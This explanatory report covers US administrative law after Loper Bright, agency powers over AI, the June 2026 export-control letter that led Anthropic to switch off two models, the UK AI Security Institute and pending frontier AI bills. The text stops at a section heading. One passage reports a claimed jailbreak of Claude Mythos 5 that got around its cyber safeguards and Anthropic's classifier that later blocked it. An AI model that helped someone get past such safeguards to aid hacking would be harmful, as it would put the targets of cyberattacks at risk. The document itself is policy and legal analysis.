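# Administrative law for AI regulation, and legal careers in the agencies that apply it

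## How do US agencies get power over AI, and what changed when Chevron deference ended?

Administrative law governs what government agencies may do, what procedures they must follow, and how courts review their actions. In the United States, an agency has only the power Congress gives it by statute. Neither the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, nor the Commerce Department, which runs export controls, has general authority over artificial intelligence. Each can act on an AI company only where a statute covers what the company does. As of early December 2026, Congress has passed none of the main bills on frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Agencies therefore work mostly with statutes written for other purposes, and their power over AI depends heavily on how broadly judges read those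 statutes.

Under Chevron deference, a rule the Supreme Court set in 1984, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if the judges would have read it differently. The Court abandoned that rule in June 2024.

### What an agency can do, and what a court can undo

An agency can make a rule, which binds everyone within its scope much as a statute does. It can issue an order to a named party, such as a license, a penalty, or the Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to the AI developer Anthropic. It can bring an enforcement action against someone it accuses of breaking existing law. It can also publish guidance, which is advice or standards that do not themselves bind the public.

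The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 (APA), which governs how federal agencies act, sets the usual procedure for making a binding rule, called notice-and-comment rulemaking. The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the statute it relies on. Anyone may then comment, commonly for one or two months, and the agency must consider the comments and answer the significant ones. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, and the rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later. The process often takes more than a year, which is a long time in AI. Agencies can issue guidance without these steps, but ignoring guidance is not in itself illegal.

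A company harmed by a rule can sue. The court sets the rule aside if the agency exceeded its statutory power, skipped a required step, or made an "arbitrary and capricious" choice. The standard account of that last test comes from *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, a 1983 case over the repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts. An agency fails the test if it relied on factors Congress did not mean it to consider, overlooked an important part of the problem, gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence, or reached a result too implausible to attribute to expertise, but not merely because the judge would have chosen a different policy.

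So in a lawsuit over a rule, the parties usually dispute both whether the statute allows the agency to take this kind of action, the question Chevron addressed, and whether the agency chose sensibly among the actions it may take.

### From Chevron to Loper Bright

The 1984 Chevron case concerned the meaning of "stationary source" in the Clean Air Act. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had let states treat a whole industrial plant as one source, so a company could add a polluting machine if it cut pollution from another. The Supreme Court upheld the EPA's reading using a two-step test. A court first asked whether Congress had directly addressed the question, using all the ordinary tools of interpretation. If it had, the court followed Congress's answer. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the court asked only whether the agency's reading was permissible.

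The U.S. Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* by six votes to three in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024). The case concerned a Commerce Department rule that made fishing companies pay for the observers they had to carry on board. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the majority, relied on section 706 of the APA, which tells the reviewing court to decide "all relevant questions of law". He reasoned that an ambiguity is often an accident of drafting, not a sign that Congress wanted the agency to resolve it. He wrote that every statute has a single best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it, that courts must find that meaning, and that any other reading is "not permissible".

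The opinion that ended Chevron deference still leaves agencies some influence in court. Under *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944), judges may give weight to an agency's view if they find it persuasive. They give it more weight when the agency's reasoning is careful and consistent, and a view that rests on facts within the agency's expertise may be especially informative. Courts still review policy choices and findings of fact deferentially, because the APA provides for that. Earlier rulings that relied on Chevron to uphold a particular agency action also stand.

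For AI, the most important agency power that survived the end of Chevron is the discretion Congress delegates. The majority that overruled Chevron wrote that the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress gave the agency discretion. Congress may do this expressly, by letting an agency define a term. It may also tell the agency to fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". One of the majority's examples is a nuclear safety statute that requires companies to report a defect that could create a "substantial safety hazard", as defined by Nuclear Regulatory Commission regulations. In such cases, the court decides the limits of the delegated power and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

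AI came up when the U.S. Supreme Court heard the companion case, *Relentless v. Department of Commerce* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan asked the fishing companies' lawyer, Roman Martinez, to imagine that Congress passes an AI bill full of delegations to agencies. She said the bill would still leave gaps, since Congress "can hardly see a week in the future", and asked whether Congress would want courts or people who know about AI to fill them. Martinez answered that Congress has to set the rules for AI and can "delegate some policymaking discretion to agencies", but that courts must interpret the finished law. Justice Brett Kavanaugh then suggested that Congress could manage without Chevron by using broad words like "reasonable", and Martinez agreed.

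But Kagan had asked about gaps that Congress leaves without any such word, and Martinez's only answer was that courts would fill them. She also asked whether Congress could write Chevron back into law, and he said he thought the Constitution would not allow it. The majority later based its ruling on the APA, an ordinary statute that Congress can amend, but Justice Clarence Thomas wrote separately that the Constitution forbids such deference. An AI law that told judges to accept the regulator's reasonable reading of every ambiguity would therefore face a constitutional challenge from the start.

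### A worked example: the 10^26 line

Suppose Congress passes a law requiring developers to test any "highly capable" model before release, and puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge. After notice and comment, the Secretary issues a rule defining a model as highly capable if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer has used twice that many to train a model that performs only moderately well. It sues to avoid running the tests.

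Under Chevron, the Secretary wins. Congress has not specified how capable a "highly capable" model must be, so the court moves to the second step and asks whether the Secretary's reading is permissible. It is, because more computation has generally produced more capable models, and a developer can count operations before it has a finished model to examine. The court must uphold the computation threshold even if the judge would have preferred performance tests.

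Under Loper Bright the developer probably wins. The ordinary meaning of "capable" concerns what a model can do, but the rule measures the computation used to train it. The plaintiff's model exceeds the threshold yet performs unimpressively, while improved training methods keep producing strong models with less computation. The Secretary can argue that the department's technical judgment deserves respect, but that would not allow the department to define capability by a proxy. Pointing to a general power to make rules under the act would not help much either. *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*, Thomson Reuters' coverage of a panel, quotes one lawyer as saying that such a grant "in and of itself, is not going to be sufficient", whereas a grant that carries some discretion can be. A court might find that discretion in the word "highly", which is at least as flexible as "appropriate",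 but a careful agency would not rely on this. It would define capability by performance and use the 10^26 threshold only to decide which models to examine first.

If the statute instead covers any "highly capable model, as defined by the Secretary", the Secretary again wins on the statutory question, but for a different reason than under Chevron. The court decides for itself what the statute means and concludes that Congress left the definition to the Secretary. That discretion has limits, since the Secretary could not define a spam filter as a highly capable model, but the 10^26 threshold is well within them. The developer still has a credible argument that the rule is arbitrary and capricious. If commenters showed that models trained with a tenth of the computation now do equally well, and the Secretary never answered, the court can send the rule back.

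The added words also let the Secretary change the threshold. Without them, the court's best reading stays fixed until Congress amends the law. Under Chevron, an agency could switch from one reasonable reading to another, and the Loper Bright majority criticized this as a source of instability. The majority may have overestimated the problem. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes a study by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack of D.C. Circuit decisions from 2004 on, which found that agencies rarely reversed a reading once a court had upheld it under Chevron. For an AI threshold, some freedom to reverse is desirable.

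### Major questions

Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to decide matters of vast economic or political significance. The leading case is *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022). The Clean Air Act required the EPA to base its limits for power plants on the "best system of emission reduction", and the agency set limits that assumed a shift of electricity generation from coal to gas, wind and solar. The Court held that a vague phrase in a seldom-used section did not give the agency such a consequential power, even though the word "system", read on its own, might well cover that shift.

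This poses little risk to the invented testing law, because Congress itself ordered the tests. The risk would be high for an agency that tried to use an old trade or consumer protection statute to create a licensing regime, in which nobody may train or release a model without prior approval.

How much the major questions doctrine matters has been less clear since February 2026, when the U.S. Supreme Court struck down the President's emergency tariffs by six votes to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The President had relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 statute that lets him "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property in an emergency. Roberts and Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine, noting that no President had used the act for tariffs in half a century. Kagan and Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson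 agreed on the result but declined to use the doctrine. They thought ordinary interpretation was enough, because a power to regulate does not normally include a power to tax. All six joined the part of the opinion based on the statute's text.

The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) concludes that the doctrine now "appears more tenuous". That seems right as a count of votes in this case, but the three dissenters, Thomas, Kavanaugh and Samuel Alito, had all joined the majority in *West Virginia*, and they have not given up the doctrine in general. The case leaves open whether the doctrine applies to foreign affairs and emergencies. Roberts and the two justices who joined him saw no exception for either, but with only three votes their view does not bind lower courts. This matters for AI because export controls and emergency powers are among the first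 tools a President would use. A company challenging such a measure would do well to argue the plain meaning of the statute first, since that argument won six votes.

### Old rules, new challengers

Three days after *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court decided *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System*. Corner Post, a truck stop in North Dakota, opened in 2018 and later challenged a 2011 rule on debit card fees. The default time limit for suing the federal government is six years. Lower courts had counted from the day the agency issued the rule, but the Supreme Court counted from the day the rule first injured the plaintiff.

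A new company can thus challenge an old rule, which matters for AI because many developers are new. A developer founded in 2025 can argue that a 1990s regulation applied to it never had a proper basis in the statute, and the judge will look for the statute's best reading without Chevron deference. Rules that have never been litigated are the most exposed. The decision left alone the shorter deadlines that many statutes set, and rules that the Supreme Court has already upheld keep their protection. *De Novo Review Is Working* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026) notes that it is unsettled whether rules upheld only by an appeals court are protected too.

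### What courts have done since 2024

*The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (Craig, 2025) is the first systematic count of court decisions citing Loper Bright. Robin Kundis Craig, a law professor at the University of Kansas, collected every decision that cited the case between June 28 and December 27, 2024, from state courts (28), the Supreme Court (10) and the federal appeals courts (111). She added the 121 federal trial court decisions that seriously engaged with it, based on labels in the legal database Westlaw, and left out about 150 that mentioned it in passing.

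In direct challenges to new rules, federal courts fully upheld the rule 6 times and blocked it, struck it down or sent it back 31 times, a failure rate of 83.8%. Courts upheld 54 agency orders, including permits and enforcement, and rejected 22 in whole or in part. The 83.8% figure overstates the effect of Loper Bright. Several of the decisions concern the same rule, some are only temporary blocks, and Craig thinks courts would have rejected many of these rules anyway. Her sample also shows that judges can disagree about a statute's best reading. In July 2024 a federal judge in Pennsylvania sided with the FTC on its ban on non-compete clauses in employment contracts, and in August a federal judge in Texas set the ban aside.

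Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, cover a longer period, the first 14 months, but fewer cases. They write for the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group that favors regulation. They examined 91 lower-court decisions that applied at least part of the Loper Bright analysis. They counted a decision as a win for the agency whenever the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute, even if the court rejected the rule for another reason.

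| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An earlier Chevron-based ruling controlled | 5 | 5 |
| The statute was unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| The best reading gave the agency discretion | 18 | 16 |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 |
| All | 91 | 52 |

The total is 57%, compared with more than 70% in studies of the Chevron years. The third row bears most on AI, because it looks like direct support for writing "as defined by the Secretary" into a statute. But it covers only 18 cases, and judges partly determine which cases fall into it, since a judge inclined to uphold the agency has reason to find that Congress granted discretion. Persuasive agency views made no visible difference. Courts weighed them in 15 of the 49 cases in the fourth row, and agencies won 8 of those 15. Appeals courts disagree about how much weight to give such views,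 as Bloomberg Law reported in *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025).

The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports Loper Bright, accepts that the win rate has fallen and welcomes the fall because it thinks Chevron encouraged agencies to overreach. It concedes that "determined judges" could use delegation to bring back something like Chevron. A Justice Department attorney played down the effect of Loper Bright in January 2026, saying that appeals courts had mostly upheld agency readings of ambiguous statutes (Lucero, 2026, *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says*). The department defends agencies in court, so it has an interest in making this claim.

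Some evidence also suggests that the doctrine never mattered much. *Deference Realities* (2026) used language models trained on experts' annotations to classify agency wins and losses in about 500,000 published federal cases, with outcomes measured from 1875 to 2020. Agencies did not consistently win more often when judges were legally required to defer, and their win rate did not clearly change after Chevron. One proposed explanation is that courts lack the time to examine most cases afresh, and that judges who do care about a case can find a way around any formula. The data stop before Loper Bright. Agencies may also have taken bolder positions when they expected deference, which would hide a real effect. Similarly, if agencies have grown more cautious since 2024, a steady win rate in recent counts would not reflect the rules they never wrote.

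### Does it cripple AI rulemaking?

In her *Loper Bright* dissent, Justice Kagan argued that Congress cannot write complete regulatory statutes and that filling the gaps often takes knowledge judges lack. Her example was the Food and Drug Administration deciding when an alpha amino acid polymer counts as a "protein". Gaps appear faster in AI law, and delegation helps only where Congress foresaw the need for it. Suppose a law lets an agency define "highly capable" but doesn't define "model". If a developer releases a team of agents built from five smaller systems, each below the "highly capable" threshold, a court will decide whether the team is one model or five.

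The opposing view is that the end of Chevron changes little where Congress writes clearly, and for a new statute this is mostly convincing. Drafters know which phrases give an agency discretion. They can let the agency define every term in the act and add words like "reasonable" wherever they expect the technology to change. The agency then has to defend its reasons and evidence, as it always did. But Congress may not reach the political agreement such drafting takes, and very broad grants raise problems under the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional limit on how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. That limit is relevant to the bills of 2026.

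But the clear-drafting argument doesn't help with existing statutes, which are what agencies have for AI today. Craig recommends watching how Loper Bright is used against attempts "to make 20th-century statutes relevant to 21st-century issues". A general AI rule under an old consumer or trade statute is such an attempt. It would need to survive a court's search for the statute's best reading, probably a major questions argument, and challengers who did not exist when Congress passed the law. An agency lawyer relying on such a statute therefore has good reason to prefer an order against one company to a rule for all of them.

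## What can the FTC, NIST, the Commerce Department and the UK AI Security Institute do now?

In June 2026, the Commerce Department issued an order against one company, Anthropic, in a letter about export controls that led it to switch off its two newest models worldwide. The other main bodies that oversee AI have weaker tools. The FTC can act against companies that mislead or unfairly harm consumers, but usually only after they have done so. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly rely on developers' permission to test models.

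### The FTC

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. It is unfair if it is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Neither test is limited to particular technologies, so the FTC can use both against an AI company without a new law. But it cannot use them to make every developer test its models before release, or to block a model's release merely because the model is powerful.

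The FTC can compel companies to answer questions. In September 2025 it ordered seven, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. It can also bring a case, and many cases end in a consent order, in which the company accepts restrictions without a trial. A first violation of Section 5 generally carries no fine, but a company that breaks an order can be fined more than $50,000 per violation.

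Breaking an FTC rule carries similar penalties, so a rule on AI would let the commission fine first offenders. But the FTC must make general consumer protection rules through a 1975 procedure that is slower than ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking. It must publish an advance notice before the proposal, have reason to believe that the practice it wants to regulate is prevalent, and offer a hearing at which parties can sometimes cross-examine witnesses. The FTC opened such a proceeding on commercial surveillance and data security in August 2022. The proceeding was still under way when the Supreme Court decided Loper Bright almost two years later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Chevron Decision Will Impact Privacy and AI Regulations*.

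The FTC's recent AI orders are mostly about advertising. In August 2025 it finalized one against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, while testing cited by the commission put the figure at 53%. In December 2024 the FTC barred the writing tool Rytr from offering a service that generates customer reviews, because users could post the results as genuine. A year later, under new leadership, the commission set that order aside, concluding that the complaint had not shown a violation of Section 5 and that the order burdened AI innovation. The reversal matters for frontier models too, because to act against a developer whose model helps hackers, the FTC would need a similar theory, that a company can be responsible for what customers do with a general tool.

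A December 2025 executive order also told the FTC to explain within 90 days how Section 5 applies to AI. The March 11 deadline passed without an announcement, as Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* (2026) noted later that month. Any such statement would only be guidance.

### NIST and CAISI

NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. In 2020 Congress told it to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and NIST published one in 2023. Nobody has to follow it unless a contract or another law requires it.

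NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have offered their models for testing since 2024, and several other leading companies joined in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the original agreements did not provide for publishing the results. A developer that refuses testing breaks no law, and CAISI cannot delay a release because of test results. CAISI needs no consent to test a model that anyone can download, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

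CAISI's findings can have more effect when another part of the Commerce Department uses them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can bar a company from exporting something without a license.

### The letter of June 12, 2026

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign national anywhere in the world access to either model, including foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

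Lutnick had used an is-informed letter, which BIS sends to tell one company that it needs a license for specified exports, without making a general rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that Lutnick's letter also threatened criminal charges.

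According to the administration, Anthropic had dismissed a serious warning. An official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said that another company had claimed it could jailbreak Mythos (get around its safeguards), and that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The other company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, as saying the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job.

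Anthropic thought the jailbreak was minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a technique that amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but said every model the company tested could do this too, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. These are a company's tests of its own product, but the letter contained no technical findings to contradict them. If the tests are right, the department took two models away while leaving others available that could do the same things.

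The controls ended in two steps. On June 26, Lutnick lifted the license requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organizations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that he reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted until June 30, when the department lifted the controls on both models. It became available again the next day.

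By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company had also committed to giving the government expanded early access to future models, along with staff and computing power for its testing. No statute requires a developer to provide any of this.

### Is using a model remotely an "export"?

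The letter cited two authorities, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, such as informing a person that a license is required. The second, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), is a regulation that lets BIS require a license for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that they will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Lutnick used this regulation to cover every foreigner, including Canadians, which Mayer Brown calls unprecedented.

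Both authorities also require an export, or one of the related transfers that the act covers. When a customer abroad uses Fable 5, the customer sends a prompt and receives an answer, but the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) stay on a server. BIS wrote in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and those opinions were still on its website in June.

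The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the department might answer. Access to a model might amount to a release of its technology, because foreign developers can copy some of the model's abilities by sending it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a process called distillation. But under the export rules, giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why the rules should treat distillation differently.

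Rozenshtein suggests a better argument. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might include a model's answer to a request for help with a cyberattack. This reading could justify controlling dangerous answers, but to justify blocking all foreign access, the department would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop such answers, which the two sides disputed.

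In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill, which critics of the letter cite, is weak evidence that BIS lacks this power today, because legislators often pass bills to settle doubts about existing law. The advisory opinions are stronger evidence, and the department probably has the worse case on the ordinary meaning of "export". Its case is much better when it comes to Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights.

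In January 2025, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of the most advanced closed models on the control list, using a threshold of 10^26 training operations. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. Harvard Law Review describes the rule as rescinded, while Mayer Brown, writing in June 2026, refers only to a policy of non-enforcement. Mayer Brown's wording is safer, because a rule stays in the Code of Federal Regulations until another published rule removes it.

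### What a court could review

Most of the APA does not apply to export controls. Section 4821, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* title, exempts the Commerce Department's work under the 2018 act from notice-and-comment rulemaking and from the APA's provisions on judicial review. The exceptions concern hearings before the department imposes penalties. A previous export control law had the same exemption in the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* section, but it also included a request from Congress, absent from section 4821, for public comment on new controls where practicable.

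A company cannot use the APA to argue that an is-informed letter is arbitrary and capricious. It also cannot rely directly on Loper Bright, because that decision rests on section 706 of the APA, which does not apply here. A judge may well still interpret the export statute independently, but the company first needs another legal basis to sue.

A company can appeal some Commerce Department decisions within the department, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review* rules. It can also sue on the ground that the department acted beyond its legal powers (ultra vires). The D.C. Circuit allowed FedEx to bring such a claim in a 2022 case about export penalties, but FedEx lost because it could not show a clear violation of the statute. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, which rarely succeeds.

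This standard weakens the best argument against the June letter. A judge might think the department had misread "export" and still find the question too unsettled to call the error clear. The department's procedure may be easier to challenge. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817 sets for identifying emerging technologies. Kessler later told Congress that the June letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to. If the statute requires that process, a judge would have a specific command to enforce, but the department could then rely on its military intelligence regulation instead.

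Constitutional claims also remain. In a separate dispute over the Pentagon's labeling of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, a federal judge ruled in August 2026 that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights (Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)). But Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that, in the same dispute, a divided appeals panel let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain, and that Anthropic asked for a rehearing.

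No court ruled on the June letter. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued in Washington on June 23, asking the judge to vacate the order and arguing, among other things, that it exceeded the Export Control Reform Act (MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026)). Legion dropped the case once access returned, as its lawyers noted in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The controls on Fable 5 had lasted 18 days, less time than the government normally has to answer a complaint. BIS could still send a similar letter, and the same legal questions would be unresolved.

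### Licensing without a statute?

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It created a voluntary framework for models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, and their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Under Section 3(c), nothing in Section 3 authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models.

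The letter did not legally breach that promise, because section 3(c) only prevents agencies from using section 3 as authority for licensing. Section 5 preserves their existing powers under other laws. It also provides that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a developer cannot sue to keep the framework voluntary.

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is voluntary in name only. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but its evidence is good. On June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to. OpenAI released the model more widely after the administration approved it in July. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the administration reportedly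 finished the framework in early August but still had not published it by mid-October. When asked what would happen if a developer did not come forward, Kessler replied that the industry was now aware of the "tools at our disposal" for restricting a model's spread.

No law requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model, as a licensing regime would. A developer that releases a model without asking commits no offense unless it then defies a letter. For a few weeks in the summer of 2026, this differed little from licensing in practice, at least for Anthropic and OpenAI. A Just Security analysis of the order predicted that courts would immediately frustrate any permit system without plausible statutory backing. But BIS could cite a statute, and it withdrew the controls before a judge had to decide whether that statute was enough.

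Export controls are still a limited substitute for a license. They apply to foreigners, and Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified nationality could keep serving American customers, though it would lose its foreign market and perhaps much of its staff. In one way the present arrangement is probably harsher than a licensing law would be, because a company seeking a license would normally know the criteria and could challenge a refusal. The charge of licensing without a statute therefore fairly describes the pressure on the leading developers, but that pressure depends on a power that no court has tested on AI models.

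The accord of September 29, 2026 adds little to the charge. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", which covers internal controls and independent audits (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). They did not agree to seek approval for releases. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In early December the White House published dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists:

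| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
| --- | --- |
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet as a committee and check compliance |

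The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The FTC could give some of the commitments legal force. If a company told customers that an outside auditor was checking its models when none was, that could be deceptive under Section 5. It would be much harder for the FTC to act against a company that openly abandoned its commitments.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a separate legal entity. Parliament has not given it power to demand access to a model, enter an office or stop a release. It relies on the government's ordinary ability to hire staff, make agreements and spend money Parliament has approved. Developers give it access voluntarily. In the weeks before Anthropic launched Fable 5, AISI was among the outside bodies that tried to break the model's safeguards.

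If a minister tried to force a developer to submit to testing, a court would ask which law allowed it. UK judges decide for themselves what a statute means, with no counterpart to Chevron deference. They can quash a decision that goes beyond a minister's powers, follows an unfair procedure or is irrational, though they give ministers considerable latitude on national security. They cannot strike down an Act of Parliament, so a clear statute giving AISI compulsory powers would face less legal risk than an American one.

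In July 2024 the UK government said it would seek legislation on the developers of the most powerful models, but by the end of 2025 it had not introduced a bill. Even with a statute, AISI would depend on the US government for access to American models. Lutnick's letter applied to foreign governments as well as companies, so while it was in force Anthropic would have needed a license to let AISI keep testing Fable 5. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished US framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments.

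## What would a federal AI agency or licensing law look like, and would courts uphold it?

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used an export control statute to get two AI models switched off. A federal law on frontier models would give a regulator that kind of power explicitly. The three main bills would all put the regulator inside the Commerce Department, and courts would probably uphold most of their provisions. The provisions at greatest legal risk would let the government stop a model before a judge could review the order.

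Calls for a licensing agency go back to May 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked a Senate committee to create one. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how Washington then turned against regulation. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would have the Energy Department evaluate advanced models. A 2026 proposal would create an industry-funded body under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), modeled on FINRA, the private organization that oversees American stockbrokers. In September 2026, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models, in a draft that would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed the most drastic plan, which would permanently ban superintelligence and create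 a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*).

### The three bills

The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Transformer. An independent verification organization is a private body that would audit AI developers under a federal law.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
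| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan (D) | Sen. Adam Schiff (D) | Reps. Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Regulator | New, in Commerce | New, in Commerce | New, in Commerce |
| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No approval, no binding federal safety standards | Government approval | Government testing against binding federal standards |
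| Can the government block a model? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Only MONITOR is a full licensing regime, but SAFE goes further in other ways. It would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of the work, so CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

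Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act in July (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). That version barred states from imposing new duties on developers in risk disclosure, outside auditing and incident reporting. The November revision makes the federal rules a minimum that states can exceed. It also adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains its own more powerful successors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version, has not formally joined the new one.

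The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), details how private verification and emergency powers could work together. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must hire a licensed verifier. The verifier reports at least every six months to the developer and to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations, and the verifier has another seven to judge whether that is enough. A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must alert the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

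The Secretary can then issue a provisional order suspending the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days. A longer suspension requires written findings and a final order, which lasts 90 days and can be renewed.

### Delegation to the regulator and to private auditors

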